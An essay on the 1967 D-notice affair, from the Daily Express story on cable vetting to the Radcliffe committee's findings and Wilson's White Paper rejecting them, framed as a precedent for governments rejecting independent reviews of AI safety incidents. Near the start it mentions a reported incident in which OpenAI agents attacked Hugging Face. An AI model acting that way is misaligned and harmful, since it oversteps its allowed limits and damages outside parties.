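# The 1967 D-notice affair and what would happen if a government rejected an independent review of an AI safety incident

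## D-notices and inquiries by privy counsellors

The D-notice affair was a 1967 dispute between the British government and the *Daily Express*. The prime minister, Harold Wilson, accused the newspaper of breaching two D-notices, which were official requests to editors not to publish on a stated subject for reasons of national security. Three senior public figures, led by Lord Radcliffe, a judge, investigated and cleared the newspaper. In June the government rejected their main finding in a White Paper, a formal statement of its position to Parliament.

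A government could face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes the limits people set for it. An independent review is an examination of such an incident by people who work for neither the developer nor the government department concerned. The nearest real example is the report that staff of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published in August 2026 on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The question is what would happen in Britain, the United States and the European Union if a government publicly rejected the findings of such a review, and how far the events of 1967 help to answer it.

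### The D-notice system before 1967

In 1912 the Admiralty and the War Office wanted a way to keep newspapers from printing information that a future enemy could use, and officials met press representatives on 13 August to arrange one. According to *The DSMA Notice System*, a history by the DSMA Committee, which runs the system today, the press asked for and got an assurance that requests not to publish would concern only matters that really affected the national interest. Later that year officials wanted to extend the scheme to secrets that newspapers had picked up outside Whitehall. The press agreed on condition that each department named a referee whom editors could consult, that requests covered only truly secret news, and that editors stayed free to criticise policy. Wartime censorship replaced the scheme in 1914 and 1939, and the committee resumed its work after each war.

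By the 1960s the notices came from a joint body called the Services, Press and Broadcasting Committee, or D-notice committee. It had sixteen members, five from the top of government and the rest from the press and broadcasting, according to EBSCO's *Defense ("D") notices* (2023). The most senior civil servant in the Ministry of Defence chaired it. Officials told the committee what they wanted to protect, and the committee decided what to ask of editors. Radcliffe told the House of Lords in July 1967 that the committee sometimes refused the official proposal, sometimes accepted it and often reworded it (Hansard, *The D Notice System*). Lord Gardiner, the Lord Chancellor, who was defending the government in that debate, agreed that ministers did not impose D-notices on the press.

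D-notices suited some subjects better than others. Gardiner gave the example of a new military aircraft. A notice requesting that newspapers not print its capabilities did not have to reveal any of them. But a notice that precisely described an intelligence operation would disclose it, so notices on intelligence were broad. One of April 1956 covered "secret intelligence or counter intelligence methods and activities", at home or abroad, and another of October 1961 covered methods of intercepting foreign communications. Wilson later accused the *Express* of breaching these two notices. An editor could not tell from such wording whether a notice applied to a particular story, and had to ask.

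Journalists took their questions to the committee's secretary. Rear-Admiral George Thomson, the chief press censor during the Second World War, held the post from the end of the war until the early 1960s, and Colonel Lohan took over in 1962. The press had insisted that the government provide the secretary and pay for sending out the notices, so the secretary was on the Ministry of Defence's payroll while serving both the government and the press. The post had no written terms of reference. The Spectator's *The Lohan affair* (1967), an article sympathetic to Lohan, called the job that of a "secrets broker". When a journalist brought in a story about a defector or an indiscreet memoir, Lohan could get an answer from the Security Service (MI5) or the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and then advise on what would do damage. Lohan insisted to officials that political embarrassment was no ground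 for suppressing a story, and to journalists that printing certain things would be dangerous. Newspapers never quoted Lohan on these matters.

The secretary did not always use formal notices. On 1 May 1961, when the Soviet spy George Blake was about to stand trial, Thomson wrote in confidence to selected editors. History News Network's *How MI6 link of traitor George Blake was covered-up by Government* treats the letter as part of an effort to conceal that Blake had worked for MI6. That fact was presumably embarrassing as well as secret, and the distinction between the two may have been less clear in practice than the Spectator's account of Lohan suggests.

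Editors had several reasons to follow D-notices, even though the notices had no legal force. Ignoring one was no offence, as Gardiner confirmed, but publishing the same material could be an offence under the broad and vague restrictions of the Official Secrets Act of 1911. According to EBSCO, the notices showed the press what it could print without fear of prosecution, so an editor who kept within them was fairly safe. The press also had a majority on the committee that wrote the notices, and it trusted the two men who had interpreted them. Every editor received the same notice, which must have eased the fear that a rival would print what others had held back.

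Governments also benefited from the arrangement. Radcliffe, who had also examined the system in an earlier inquiry into security, thought it had given national interests a great deal of protection that would otherwise have required a new Act of Parliament. But nobody in the system could give a binding ruling on what a notice meant. If officials and an editor disagreed about its meaning, they had only the secretary's advice, and its influence depended on how much each side trusted it.

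### Why governments used privy counsellors

The Privy Council is formally the monarch's body of advisers. It has more than 700 members, whom the monarch appoints for life on the prime minister's advice. They include every cabinet minister, the leader of the opposition and senior judges. The Institute for Government's *Privy council* notes that most members are inactive. Membership matters for an inquiry because of the oath members take on joining, which commits them to keep secret the matters entrusted to them. Under a convention that grew out of this oath, ministers can brief a privy counsellor, including a political opponent, on "Privy Council terms". The Privy Council's own guidance describes the convention as entirely voluntary. The government of the day decides whether to offer a briefing, and the counsellor may decline it but must keep it confidential if they accept.

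The Privy Council (2025) gives this reason for setting up committees of privy counsellors to look into particular questions. Ministers or Parliament appoint such a committee for one task, and it then dissolves. It neither reports to the Privy Council's office nor depends on it. Subjects since the 1950s have included interrogation in Northern Ireland, the events before the invasion of the Falkland Islands, and intelligence on Iraqi weapons. The House of Commons Library's *The Privy Council* (2024) records that four members of the Iraqi weapons committee became privy counsellors so that they could serve on it. Being a privy counsellor gives a member access to the evidence, and a prime minister who wants someone on a committee can arrange the appointment.

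The other attraction was political. When a minister tells Parliament that the facts are reassuring but secret, the opposition cannot check this. A senior opposition politician who has read the papers can vouch for the minister's account, or decline to. In February 1967 Wilson appointed Emanuel Shinwell, a senior Labour figure, and Selwyn Lloyd, a Conservative nominated by the leader of the opposition, to the committee alongside Radcliffe. Wilson told the Commons that the House wanted their experience and not their political views (Hansard, 1967).

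Wilson's model was a 1957 committee on the interception of communications. In 1956 the Home Secretary, later Viscount Tenby, had let the Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, see transcripts of calls tapped on the line of a man named Hill, who called himself "King of the underworld". The transcripts concerned the conduct of a barrister named Marrinan. When MPs demanded to know how much tapping went on, Tenby's successor, R. A. Butler, would not give the number of warrants. Viscount Hinchingbrooke, a Conservative MP, said a debate was unlikely to calm anyone, since Butler would be just as restricted there as in answering questions. Butler half agreed that "something rather more than a debate" might be necessary (Hansard, 1957). That evening, 27 June, Butler and the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, met the Labour and Liberal leaders.

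Two days later the government appointed three privy counsellors: Sir Norman Birkett, a judge; Lord Monckton, a former Conservative minister; and Patrick Gordon Walker, a Labour MP. According to their report (Committee of Privy Councillors, 1957), they held twelve private meetings to hear oral evidence and questioned every Home Secretary who had held office since 1939. They called for files at random, visited a telephone-tapping centre and had one of their own conversations recorded. They examined twenty years of activity under governments of both parties. They did not publish the evidence, following the example of a secret parliamentary committee of 1844.

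They did publish some of the figures that Butler had withheld. Between 1937 and 1956 the authorities had intercepted an average of 130 telephone lines and 501 letters and telegrams a year. The committee combined security cases with police, customs and Post Office cases so that no foreign service could work out the security total, and it advised ministers not to release such figures again. Readers could learn that tapping was rarer than many had feared, but they had to trust the committee on most of the details behind the figures.

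Macmillan published the report in full on 31 October 1957 and accepted all its recommendations, and the Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, joined in thanking the members. This was an easy test of the method, because the committee had approved of interception in principle and the one minister whose decision it criticised had already left the Home Office. The 1967 committee contradicted a sitting prime minister on a charge he had made in person.

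The 1957 report also affected the D-notices. Viscount Dilhorne, a former Conservative Lord Chancellor who opened the Lords debate of July 1967, said that editors had afterwards received a special notice stating that no D-notice protected telephone tapping. They then had to read the older notices with this exception in mind, although the text had not changed. Dilhorne thought it at least arguable that the exception also covered the inspection of cables, which was the subject of the *Express* story.

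### Findings and recommendations

A reviewer's findings are conclusions about what happened or whether someone broke a standard, while recommendations are proposals about what to do next. In the 1957 report, the committee found that Tenby's decision to let the Bar Council see the transcripts "was a mistaken decision", though not an unreasonable one. It recommended that ministers should never again disclose intercepted material to private individuals or bodies. Macmillan's statement, in the Hansard (1957) report for 31 October, accepted the recommendations but did not mention the finding about Tenby.

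A committee of privy counsellors can advise a government but cannot make ministers agree with it or act on its advice. Dilhorne conceded this in the Lords while attacking the Wilson government for rejecting the 1967 report, but he argued that a government needs a strong justification for turning down a committee it chose itself. Even a government's acceptance of a report has limited force. In a 1959 Commons debate on telephone tapping, the mover of the motion argued that the Home Secretary had breached Macmillan's acceptance of the 1957 report. Hansard's *Telephone Tapping* shows that one of the two complaints was about disclosure to a body outside the public service, which the committee had advised against.

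Rejecting a finding nevertheless has a different effect from rejecting a recommendation. Radcliffe told the Lords that a government could accept or reject recommendations, but could not strictly "reject" a report: "The Report stands". Ministers could say that they disagreed with it, much as a football supporter could say that the referee had got last year's Cup Final wrong, but the result would stay the same. Radcliffe's point is fair, because refusing a recommendation that needs government action usually means that nothing happens, while a finding about past events remains in print after ministers have said they disagree with it, and anyone can compare the committee's reasons with theirs.

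The Wilson government used the word "reject" anyway, and the term is still used. For an AI review, rejection means that a government publicly states that it does not accept a finding. Saying nothing, delaying an answer or refusing only the recommendations is not rejection. A government can also reject findings and still act on recommendations. In a written answer to the Commons in January 1968 (Hansard, 1968), Wilson said the government had carried out the Radcliffe committee's proposals on the secretary's role, the membership of the D-notice committee and the rewriting of one notice.

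### Precedent in politics

Politicians use "precedent" to mean an earlier episode that somebody can cite to make a present course look normal or proper. Nobody has to follow it, whereas judges in English courts may have to follow an earlier decision. When Jeremy Thorpe, the Liberal leader, complained in February 1967 that the new committee had no Liberal member, and called the example of 1957 an "indefensible Conservative precedent", Wilson replied that it was a useful one and offered to discuss changing it for some future occasion. In 2004 the government announced that its committee on Iraqi weapons intelligence would "follow the precedent" of the Falklands committee in its procedures (Hansard, 2004), though ministers could have chosen different ones.

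Politicians can also try to stop an episode from becoming a precedent. Butler told the Commons in 1957 that the government did not intend the disclosure to the Bar Council to set one. Ten years later Dilhorne admitted that he had once moved a Commons motion inviting the House to reject a committee's conclusions, and he expected opponents to bring this up. He argued that it was no precedent for what Wilson had done, because the motion had been based almost entirely on quotations from the committee's own report.

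## How a newspaper story led to an inquiry, February 1967

### Lawson's story

On Tuesday 14 February 1967 a former student named Robert Lawson told the *Daily Mail* that the authorities were collecting and reading private telegrams sent overseas. Lawson had watched the collection and thought the practice was new, but section 4 of the Official Secrets Act 1920 let ministers demand copies of telegrams from the cable companies, and governments had used the power ever since. Lohan (1967) wrote in *Slandered out of business* that Lawson was dissatisfied with his treatment at the *Mail* and went to the *Express* on Thursday 16 February. There he saw Chapman Pincher, a defence and espionage journalist and Lohan's "best customer" for D-notice advice. Lawson did not ask for money at first. By June he was demanding £1,000 and the *Express* had decided not to pay, according to Shinwell's speech in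 the Commons debate on the affair (Hansard).

Pincher spent that Thursday checking the story by telephone. The Ministry of Defence press office called it "ludicrous". Lord Gardiner later explained that the ministry called the claim nonsense because Post Office telegrams did not go there. The denial was presumably accurate about where the telegrams went but otherwise misleading. A Post Office press officer told Pincher that there was some substance in the story, since some cables did go for inspection. Viscount Dilhorne complained in the Lords debate, also reported in Hansard, that the government's written submission to the inquiry described the Post Office as having called the story untrue. The press officer corrected this when he gave evidence; otherwise, the submission might have made Pincher look like a liar.

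Pincher also rang Lohan and asked whether a D-notice applied, and Lohan said that none did. They later disagreed about how much Pincher had told him. Lohan remembered a conversation of a few seconds about the Ministry of Defence collecting Post Office telegrams, while Pincher said that he had told Lohan the whole story. Dilhorne thought Lohan's memory was probably at fault, because both press officers whom Pincher rang that day remembered him speaking of cables generally. That is a reasonable inference, but it does not prove what Pincher said in the third call, to Lohan. In either version, Pincher had asked the official whom journalists were supposed to ask and got a plain answer. Lohan never told any other official about this answer.

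### The Foreign Office meeting

Very early on Friday 17 February, a colleague who worked for the Foreign Office telephoned Lohan at home in Kent. Lohan learned that the *Mail* had the story too, and he later wrote that he had not known what was at stake until then. The colleague asked Lohan whether he could hold the newspapers off. Lohan replied that he thought he could, on the basis of the D-notices of April 1956 and October 1961.

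Officials from the departments concerned met at the Foreign Office that afternoon. They knew exactly what the intelligence operation was and concluded that both notices covered it. Lohan was not there. Gardiner told the Lords that Lohan had not gone through the security checks needed to hear the details, a point that became part of a bitter argument about him that summer. The officials telephoned Lohan and told him to assure Pincher that the notices applied, but to say as little as possible about the operation. One official thought Pincher might use anything Lohan told him in confidence. Lohan agreed, and later told the inquiry that giving Pincher or his editor the truth would have been "disastrous".

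It is hard to establish what Lohan believed about the notices. In his article of June 1967 he presented them as his own suggestion for holding the story. But the inquiry found that he had doubted whether they applied and had not told the officials. On 22 February, before anyone had announced an inquiry, he wrote to the chairman of the D-notice committee that his briefings "were not consistent" and could not support the claim that officials had specifically asked him to confront the newspapers with the two notices. William Deedes, Lohan's constituency MP, argued in the June debate that the officials had both insisted that the notices applied and warned Lohan not to press them too hard in case he aroused suspicion. Perhaps Lohan saw the notices as a way to open the conversation and did not expect them to settle it.

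Both newspapers agreed to hold the story until Monday. The Foreign Secretary, George Brown, heard about it from his department on the Friday, but nobody senior in the government approached the *Express* over the weekend.

### The Monday lunch and the *Daily Mail*

Lohan had arranged to see Pincher at his office on the morning of Monday 20 February, but both men were busy, so they met over lunch at L'Ecu de France, a restaurant in Jermyn Street. Pincher estimated that the meal lasted from 1.05 until about 2.45, according to *Who dunnett?* (Waugh, 1967), a satirical article that quotes from the published evidence. Shinwell questioned both men closely about holding such a conversation in a public restaurant and about how much they had drunk. Pincher recalled that he had a glass of white wine, Lohan had a small dry martini, and they shared a bottle of red. Lohan said he had drunk the martini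 and one and a half glasses of wine, followed by eleven cups of black coffee.

Lohan brought copies of the two D-notices and produced them at the start. Pincher said he knew them by heart. He argued that cable vetting was like telephone tapping, which editors already understood to be outside the notices. Lohan then put the papers away and appealed to Pincher on general grounds of national interest. By Pincher's account, Lohan had said that one notice did not apply, that the other applied only marginally, and that he would not pursue it. Lohan said he had suggested setting the notices aside only so they could get on with the argument, and that he had gone on arguing in the spirit of the notices. He insisted that he had brought them only to explain that they did apply.

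The two men agreed on some things. Pincher understood that Lohan was making an urgent appeal for the government, and he promised to put the case to his editor, Derek Marks, and tell Lohan the result. Lohan left thinking that he had probably succeeded, but he may have been too hopeful. According to Lohan's own evidence, Pincher had asked him whether he would print the story if he were the editor, and Lohan had laughed and not replied.

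Lohan then went straight to the *Daily Mail*, where he saw the managing editor, Matthewman, and the journalist Angus Macpherson, to whom Lawson had first brought the story. They agreed to keep holding it. According to the *Mail*'s evidence, Lohan made a personal appeal, said he was not relying on the two notices, and told them that a specific operation was in progress, which he had not told Pincher. Waugh wrote that there was no such operation. The *Mail* also took a broader view of its obligations than Pincher did. Its defence correspondent assumed that a story of this kind had to go to the D-notice committee or its secretary. Charles Pannell, a Labour MP who had studied the evidence, told the Commons that the newspaper treated a government request made through Lohan as comparable to a D-notice.

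Lohan's conversation at the *Mail* also makes Pincher's account of the lunch somewhat more likely, at least on whether Lohan told him clearly that publication would breach a notice. Dilhorne thought it would be odd for Lohan to have relied on the notices with Pincher and then disclaimed them at another newspaper immediately afterwards. Sir Peter Rawlinson, a former Solicitor-General who represented the *Express* at the inquiry, kept two notebooks on the case. Their catalogue entry, Churchill Archives Centre's *D-notice affair* (2012), lists a detailed record of reported conversations between the parties, including Pincher and Lohan.

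### The night of 20 February

During the afternoon Lohan told the Foreign Office that he thought all would be well, and Brown decided not to intervene personally. The *Express* held its editorial conference at about 5.45. Pincher told Marks that Lohan had said no D-notice applied, and shortly after six Marks decided to publish.

Pincher and Lohan spoke again at about 6.30. Pincher did not reveal that Marks had decided to publish, and promised to ring again if the newspaper was going to print. He admitted to the inquiry that he had kept quiet because Lohan would have felt bound in fairness to tell the *Mail*, and the *Express* would have lost its scoop. Lohan remembered ringing repeatedly that evening and finding Pincher "rattled" by the nagging. In one call Pincher called him "My dear boy" and told him to get off the telephone because he was holding up the writing.

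At seven o'clock Lohan reported to Sir James Dunnett, the chairman of the D-notice committee, that he was still holding the story but was unhappy that he had heard no decision. He described himself that evening as "skating on very thin ice". Brown also heard at about seven that the *Express* might publish. At 7.25 Lohan rang Pincher's office and found that he had gone home. Lohan caught the 7.49 train to Kent, leaving his assistant instructions in case the *Express* decided against him.

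Pincher telephoned Lohan at home at 9.40 and said, "You've lost." (Gardiner put the call at 9.30.) The presses were already running for the Glasgow edition. Lohan spoke to the night editor of the *Express* and learned that he had no authority to stop the story. Lohan also told the *Mail* that the *Express* was publishing and that the *Mail* could go ahead.

The Attorney-General told the Commons that officials and ministers could have cleared up the misunderstanding in time if Pincher had reported Marks's decision promptly, as he had promised. He was probably right, because more than three hours had passed, but he did not explain why the government relied on a promise from a journalist whom its own officials distrusted. Selwyn Lloyd, who heard the witnesses as a member of the inquiry, was certain that the *Express* would have dropped the story if someone senior enough had explained its importance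 at a reasonable hour.

Senior people now intervened, with little success. At about ten o'clock a Foreign Office official reached Brown, who was dining at a friend's house, and Brown rang the *Express* to speak to its proprietor, Sir Max Aitken. The newspaper put the call through to the Garrick Club, where Aitken, who was at a dinner, took it in the porter's box. Brown thought that Aitken was in the newspaper's office with Marks beside him, and that he had agreed to kill the story. Aitken knew nothing about the story and did not think he had agreed to kill it. An hour or more later Brown asked Bill Greig, a former political journalist, to ring Marks. Greig had never seen the D-notices. He thought at first that the article was about Brown, and asked Marks what the newspaper was saying about the Foreign Secretary.

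At 12.45 a.m. on Tuesday 21 February, Marks decided to accept that the story contravened the D-notices and ordered his staff to take it out. Five minutes later he heard that *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* were publishing it, and he reversed the order. Both were following his own newspaper. *The Times* had learned of the story from the earlier edition of the *Express*, and Lohan had given the *Mail* permission only because the *Express* had gone ahead. According to Gardiner, Lohan had meanwhile persuaded the *Mail* to hold back again, but it then obtained a copy of the London edition of the *Express* with the story across the front page.

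### Wilson's accusation and Pincher's reply

The article called cable vetting a "Big Brother" intrusion into privacy, on a level with telephone tapping and the opening of letters. It appeared on a day when Wilson was due to answer questions in the Commons. Sir John Langford-Holt, a Conservative MP, had asked days earlier how many D-notices the press had received in the last six months of 1966. Wilson answered that there had been none (Hansard, 1967). He added that one newspaper had published "a sensationalised and inaccurate story" about powers and a practice that had not changed for well over forty years. When Langford-Holt asked him to keep D-notices to a minimum, Wilson said his concern was "a clear breach of two D Notices" by the newspaper, even though it "was repeatedly warned".

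These were separate charges, and the second depended entirely on what Lohan had said to Pincher. In June the Attorney-General defended Wilson's good faith, arguing that every official adviser had told Wilson the notices applied and nobody had given him reason to think Lohan had failed to pass this on. This is a convincing defence of Wilson's honesty, but the advisers did not know about Lohan's answer on the Thursday before Wilson's statement. Shinwell thought Wilson would probably not have made the statement if he had known about all these dealings. Lohan told the inquiry that whoever briefed the prime minister had been "utterly wrong". Some of Wilson's colleagues also seem to have been alarmed. University of Warwick's *Britain's Watergate* quotes Barbara Castle, a minister in his government, as describing him at this time as "off his rocker".

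At about 4.35 that afternoon Pincher rang Lohan and read him Wilson's words. The two men again gave conflicting evidence about what was said. Pincher testified that he asked whether Lohan had said on the Thursday that the notices did not apply, and whether he still said so, and that Lohan answered yes to both. Lohan testified that he had agreed only about the Thursday conversation, when he understood the story to be about Post Office telegrams going to the Ministry of Defence. The inquiry did not settle the point.

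The next morning, Wednesday 22 February, the *Express* published a second article by Pincher, which called Wilson's statement completely untrue. Pincher reported that Lohan had asked the newspaper not to publish but had confirmed that the notices did not apply. The prime minister and the *Express* were now giving opposite accounts of Lohan's advice, and Lohan could not easily speak in public.

### From "two D notices" to "convention"

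Wilson made a prepared statement to the Commons on Thursday 23 February. He did not withdraw the original charge, but he now spoke of a breach of "the long-standing D notice convention" and later of "the whole D notice procedure". Anthony Barber, who led for the Conservatives in the June debate, accused him of starting to shift his ground. The change of wording mattered because anyone with copies of the two notices could compare them with the article, whereas the convention concerned how editors and officials ought to deal with each other. Wilson could therefore accuse the *Express* of breaching the convention even if neither notice covered cables.

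Edward Heath, the Conservative leader, pointed to the contradiction over Lohan and proposed that three privy counsellors investigate at once. Wilson refused, saying it was "a matter for the Services, Press and Broadcasting Committee", the D-notice committee. Its press members would then have had to judge another newspaper on a charge brought by the prime minister, with their own secretary as the main witness.

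The press members did not want that task. Late on Friday 24 February Lee Howard, the editor of the *Daily Mirror*, resigned from the committee, saying it would be a gross abuse to ask it to decide whether a newspaper should have suppressed a story. He also believed that the notices did not cover the article. Wilson then gave way and accepted Heath's proposal, which he had turned down only a day earlier. Nigel Birch, a Conservative MP, attributed the concession to the anger of the press, and of the *Mirror* in particular, and the timing fits that explanation. The D-notice committee never considered the case. The change was so quick that, in a written question answered on 2 March, an MP still asked Wilson about his referral of the case to the committee (Hansard, 1967). Wilson pointed the MP to his statement on Radcliffe's inquiry.

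### The terms of reference and the promise

Wilson announced the details on Tuesday 28 February, a day later than he had wanted because he had been in The Hague. Under its terms of reference, the committee was to examine "the circumstances surrounding the publication" of the article in relation to the D-notice system. It was also to consider what improvements the system needed to remain voluntary and keep the trust of both government and press.

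The first part did not mention Wilson's accusation. Gardiner relied on this in July, when he told the Lords that nobody had asked the committee to say whether the prime minister was right or whether a D-notice applied. That was literally correct, but Hansard for 28 February makes the argument look weak. Heath asked whether the committee could deal with four points from a letter he had sent and with the contents of the article. Wilson said yes, and added that the drafting had been done "with this in mind". He expected it to be one of the committee's main subjects.

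Other MPs wanted a wider inquiry. David Winnick, a Labour MP, thought the vetting of cables was far more important than the D-notices and needed urgent review. Wilson replied that the House could raise such matters after the report. Another Labour MP asked whether the committee should also look at how the Official Secrets Act protected departments from embarrassment. Wilson said the committee's terms did not cover that question, but that the committee could tell him if it felt they should. He promised to publish the report in full if possible. If security required cuts, Heath would see the material first.

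Radcliffe was an obvious choice to chair the committee. Its other members were Shinwell and Lloyd, who was Heath's nominee. A week earlier, Wilson had quoted to the Commons from Radcliffe's 1962 report on security, including the remark that the D-notice system depended on goodwill and very little else.

Thorpe wanted a Liberal member as well because otherwise only the two parties that had operated the D-notice system in government would be judging it. Wilson noted that a Liberal prime minister had also been involved in the practice under inquiry. Thorpe then argued that a wider membership would make the report more valuable.

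Wilson gave his best-known assurance in reply to this second question. He said the government was seeking to appoint a distinguished judge and "two elder statesmen who claim the confidence of the whole House", and intended "to rely on their judgment on all of these very difficult problems". He had not included this in his opening statement. He was defending a small committee against the complaint that it was too narrow, and he did not say that the government would accept every conclusion. But the assurance covered judgment as well as facts, and "all" left no obvious exception for the meaning of a D-notice. Wilson went further in his last answer that day. He said that no government to his knowledge had used the system unless a serious issue of security was at stake, and that whether this was so in the present case "must be for the Committee to advise the House about".

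## What the Radcliffe committee found and how the government answered

### Publication on 13 June 1967

On 13 June 1967 Wilson told the Commons that the Radcliffe committee had reported and that MPs could collect copies at four o'clock. The government published its answer, the White Paper, at the same time. In his prepared statement (Hansard, 1967), Wilson thanked Radcliffe and his colleagues for their "great care and thoroughness" but did not mention that he disagreed with them. His disagreement emerged only when Heath asked whether the committee had confirmed the charge against the *Express*. Wilson said he did not have the text in front of him, but paraphrased it as saying that the article appeared at first sight to breach a D-notice, but that the committee had considered how the system worked in practice and decided there was no breach. The government still believed there was one.

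Peers learned less that afternoon. Lord Longford, the Leader of the House of Lords, read out the same statement, and Lord Brooke of Cumnor asked what the government had concluded about the events of February. According to Hansard (1967), Longford would not summarise either document and asked peers to wait a few minutes and read them.

Ministers published the whole 28-page report and, with the agreement of the committee's three members, most of the evidence, which filled more than 250 pages. They withheld some passages of evidence on security grounds, along with an annex on the most secret parts of the inquiry, which the committee itself had recommended keeping back. Heath, who saw the annex and the uncut evidence, told the Commons that the omissions were necessary. Their extent is less clear. Wilson said that they were very small in relation to the whole, but Lord Gardiner, who had also read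 everything, told the Lords in July that "very many passages" could not appear. Perhaps there were many cuts and most were short.

Lord Goodman, a lawyer who had recently served on a royal commission on tribunals of inquiry, complained that everybody had got "the very worst of both worlds" because the committee had heard its witnesses in private and the government had then printed what they said. He would have preferred public hearings, with brief closed sessions for any secrets. Still, readers in 1967 could compare the committee's conclusions with the testimony, which outsiders had not been able to do for the 1957 inquiry into telephone tapping.

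Radcliffe told the Lords that he had read the White Paper several times with great care and was still unsure of its purpose. According to Hansard, he said the government began with general paragraphs on national security, commented on selected facts, and then argued against the committee on accuracy and the meaning of the notices. It ended with what he called "a sort of lecture" on how the press should behave.

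The government also said in the White Paper that the article had done "potentially grave" damage to national security, which nobody could yet fully assess. The committee had made no such finding. On 13 June a Conservative MP, Mark Carlisle, asked whether the committee had seen all the government's grounds for believing in a breach, and Wilson said that it had. Nine days later he told the Commons that the problem of the damage "was not available to the Radcliffe Committee". Both answers could be true if the damage became apparent only after the committee had finished, but the public could not check this. The few people who had read the secret material described it differently. Gardiner thought that some of the damage was probably irreparable, while Heath said that ministers were exaggerating and that he had seen no evidence that men's lives were at stake.

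### The committee's three questions

The committee turned the first part of its terms of reference into three questions: whether the article was inaccurate, whether it breached a D-notice, and whether it broke the procedure or conventions of the D-notice system.

Lord Chalfont, a Foreign Office minister, objected in July that the committee had made up these questions itself. He thought they had turned a fact-finding body into something close to a court, with the *Express* on trial and represented by counsel. The objection is not very persuasive. Wilson had agreed in February that the committee could deal with the contents of the article, and Radcliffe told the Lords that the government could also have used counsel but had declined. Ministers also organised their own reply around the same questions, under the heading "The three main issues".

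| Question | The committee's finding | The government's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the article inaccurate? | Not in any sense that deserved criticism | Refused: it was inaccurate and gave a false impression |
| Did it breach a D-notice? | It would not be right to say so | Refused: both notices applied |
| Did it break the procedure or conventions? | No, and the editor had not decided to defy them | Mostly accepted: no deliberate defiance, but both sides had operated the system badly |

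### Whether the article was inaccurate

The committee confirmed the *Express*'s report that the authorities regularly collected and read private cables. In a passage that Gardiner read to the Lords, it explained that the Post Office and the cable companies handed over copies of the messages they sent. Sorters then set aside certain categories, a small percentage of the total, for intelligence agents to inspect. Nobody stopped or delayed the cables themselves, and the practice had not changed in recent years.

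The committee did not think it had to decide whether the article was right in every detail, which Chalfont found strange. The committee concluded that the article contained no inaccuracy that "could expose it to hostile criticism".

The government replied that the article was inaccurate all the same, and that its errors and sensational style had together created a grossly false impression. In the clearest error, a small one, the *Express* said the practice "was disclosed last night", although it and the *Daily Mail* had had the story for days. Gardiner thought the newspaper had put this in deliberately to make the story more exciting.

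Ministers cared more about the suggestion that a Labour government had begun spying on people's cables. In the White Paper they said that the article gave the impression that they were "introducing new invasions of privacy". They also relied on Pincher's second article, of 22 February, which said that "the routine vetting of all cables is more recent" than occasional checks. The committee's finding that the practice had not changed contradicted that statement. But the committee's terms of reference covered only the first article, and Radcliffe could not see how an article printed the next day showed that the first was inaccurate.

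A careful reader of the first article might not have thought the practice was new. In a passage that Chalfont quoted for a different purpose, Pincher wrote that a Secretary of State signed a special warrant for it, "regularly renewed to keep it valid". But Pincher did not say that governments had done this for more than forty years. William Price, a Labour MP and former reporter, argued that one more sentence saying so would have changed the whole impression. The omission is the government's best point about the article, and the criticism had some support in the press. In a newspaper article that another MP read to the Commons, Donald McLachlan, a former editor of the *Sunday Telegraph*, called the presentation misleading, though he did not dispute the committee's view of the facts.

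Radcliffe was unmoved by the complaint about "Big Brother". He said that most intelligence work was a form of prying, and that people called it prying or something politer depending on whether they approved of it. He also accused the government of opening its argument on accuracy with "a major misquotation" from the report.

Gardiner suggested that the two views might be reconcilable, because the committee was looking at the facts Pincher had reported and the government was looking at everything he had built on them. That seems right. In February Wilson had called the story both "sensationalised" and "inaccurate", and the committee cleared the *Express* only of inaccuracy. If ministers had settled for the charge of sensationalism, the two sides would have had little left to argue about. They insisted on both charges, although the exaggerations had no obvious connection with security. Lord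 Francis-Williams, who had run wartime press censorship, observed that the more inaccurate the story was, the less harm it could have done.

### Whether it breached the two D-notices

Most of the dispute was about the notice of April 1956, which covered "secret intelligence or counter intelligence methods and activities". The committee began with this wording, and wrote in paragraph 53 that it was "difficult to see" from a mere reading how the words could fail to apply to the inspection of cables. On the wording alone, it would have agreed with Wilson about this notice.

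The committee did not think the notice's wording settled the matter. As Radcliffe explained to the Lords, a D-notice was not an Act of Parliament, a regulation or a contract, and a lawyer could not give an absolute ruling on its meaning. The committee therefore also asked what the people who operated the system understood the notice to permit and forbid.

Nearly all the press witnesses said that the notice did not cover the story. Anthony Barber listed them when he opened for the Conservatives in the Commons debate on 22 June, which is recorded in Hansard. They included the editors of the *Daily Mirror* and the *Daily Telegraph*, and a former editor of the *Express* itself. *The Times*, the *Observer* and the *New Statesman* had come to the same conclusion. The editor and the defence correspondent of the *Daily Mail* disagreed. Editors have an interest in reading such notices narrowly, but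 the practice of the D-notice committee's secretaries also supported the narrow reading. According to Radcliffe, both Admiral Thomson and Colonel Lohan had treated the notice as asking newspapers not to write about particular people and cases, while leaving them free to mention that the authorities used a certain method. The committee accepted that this reading had prevailed in practice, and concluded in paragraph 60 that "it would not be right to say" that the article was a breach.

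The committee had reservations about the reading it had accepted. The public already knew that the authorities could open letters, inspect telegrams and tap telephones, and that some agencies had ingenious listening devices. If the notice protected only what the public did not know about, the committee was uncertain "whether there is any such thing to-day as a secret intelligence method". It could not believe that the notice was meant to protect only devices that nobody had yet discovered.

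In practice, an editor trying to avoid particular cases may not know that a general story touches on one, and the security services can hardly be expected to tell him. The committee thought the notice might now give the agencies less protection than they could fairly ask for, and it recommended rewriting the whole notice. But it would not judge the *Express* by a stricter rule than the one editors had been following.

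The committee dealt separately with the notice of October 1961, which asked newspapers not to mention methods used in "the interception of foreign communications for secret intelligence purposes". It accepted that reading cables was interception and that the purpose was secret intelligence, but it thought the words applied more naturally to other methods than to the scrutiny of cables entering and leaving Britain. Gardiner said he could not find the reason for this in the report. Cables to and from foreign countries seemed to him to be foreign communications, and Chalfont said much the same. Their criticism is fair. The committee may have been thinking of messages between other countries, but it did not say so in the passages that ministers quoted.

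The government replied that every official who worked with the D-notice system and knew about the operation believed that both notices "do apply, and always have applied". The Attorney-General and the Solicitor-General had studied the 1956 notice and had no doubt that it applied. Chalfont, who had looked after the D-notices at *The Times* as its defence correspondent, said he had never doubted that they covered this activity. But he had earlier worked in military intelligence and already knew about the operation. Barber pointed out that *The Times* took the opposite view.

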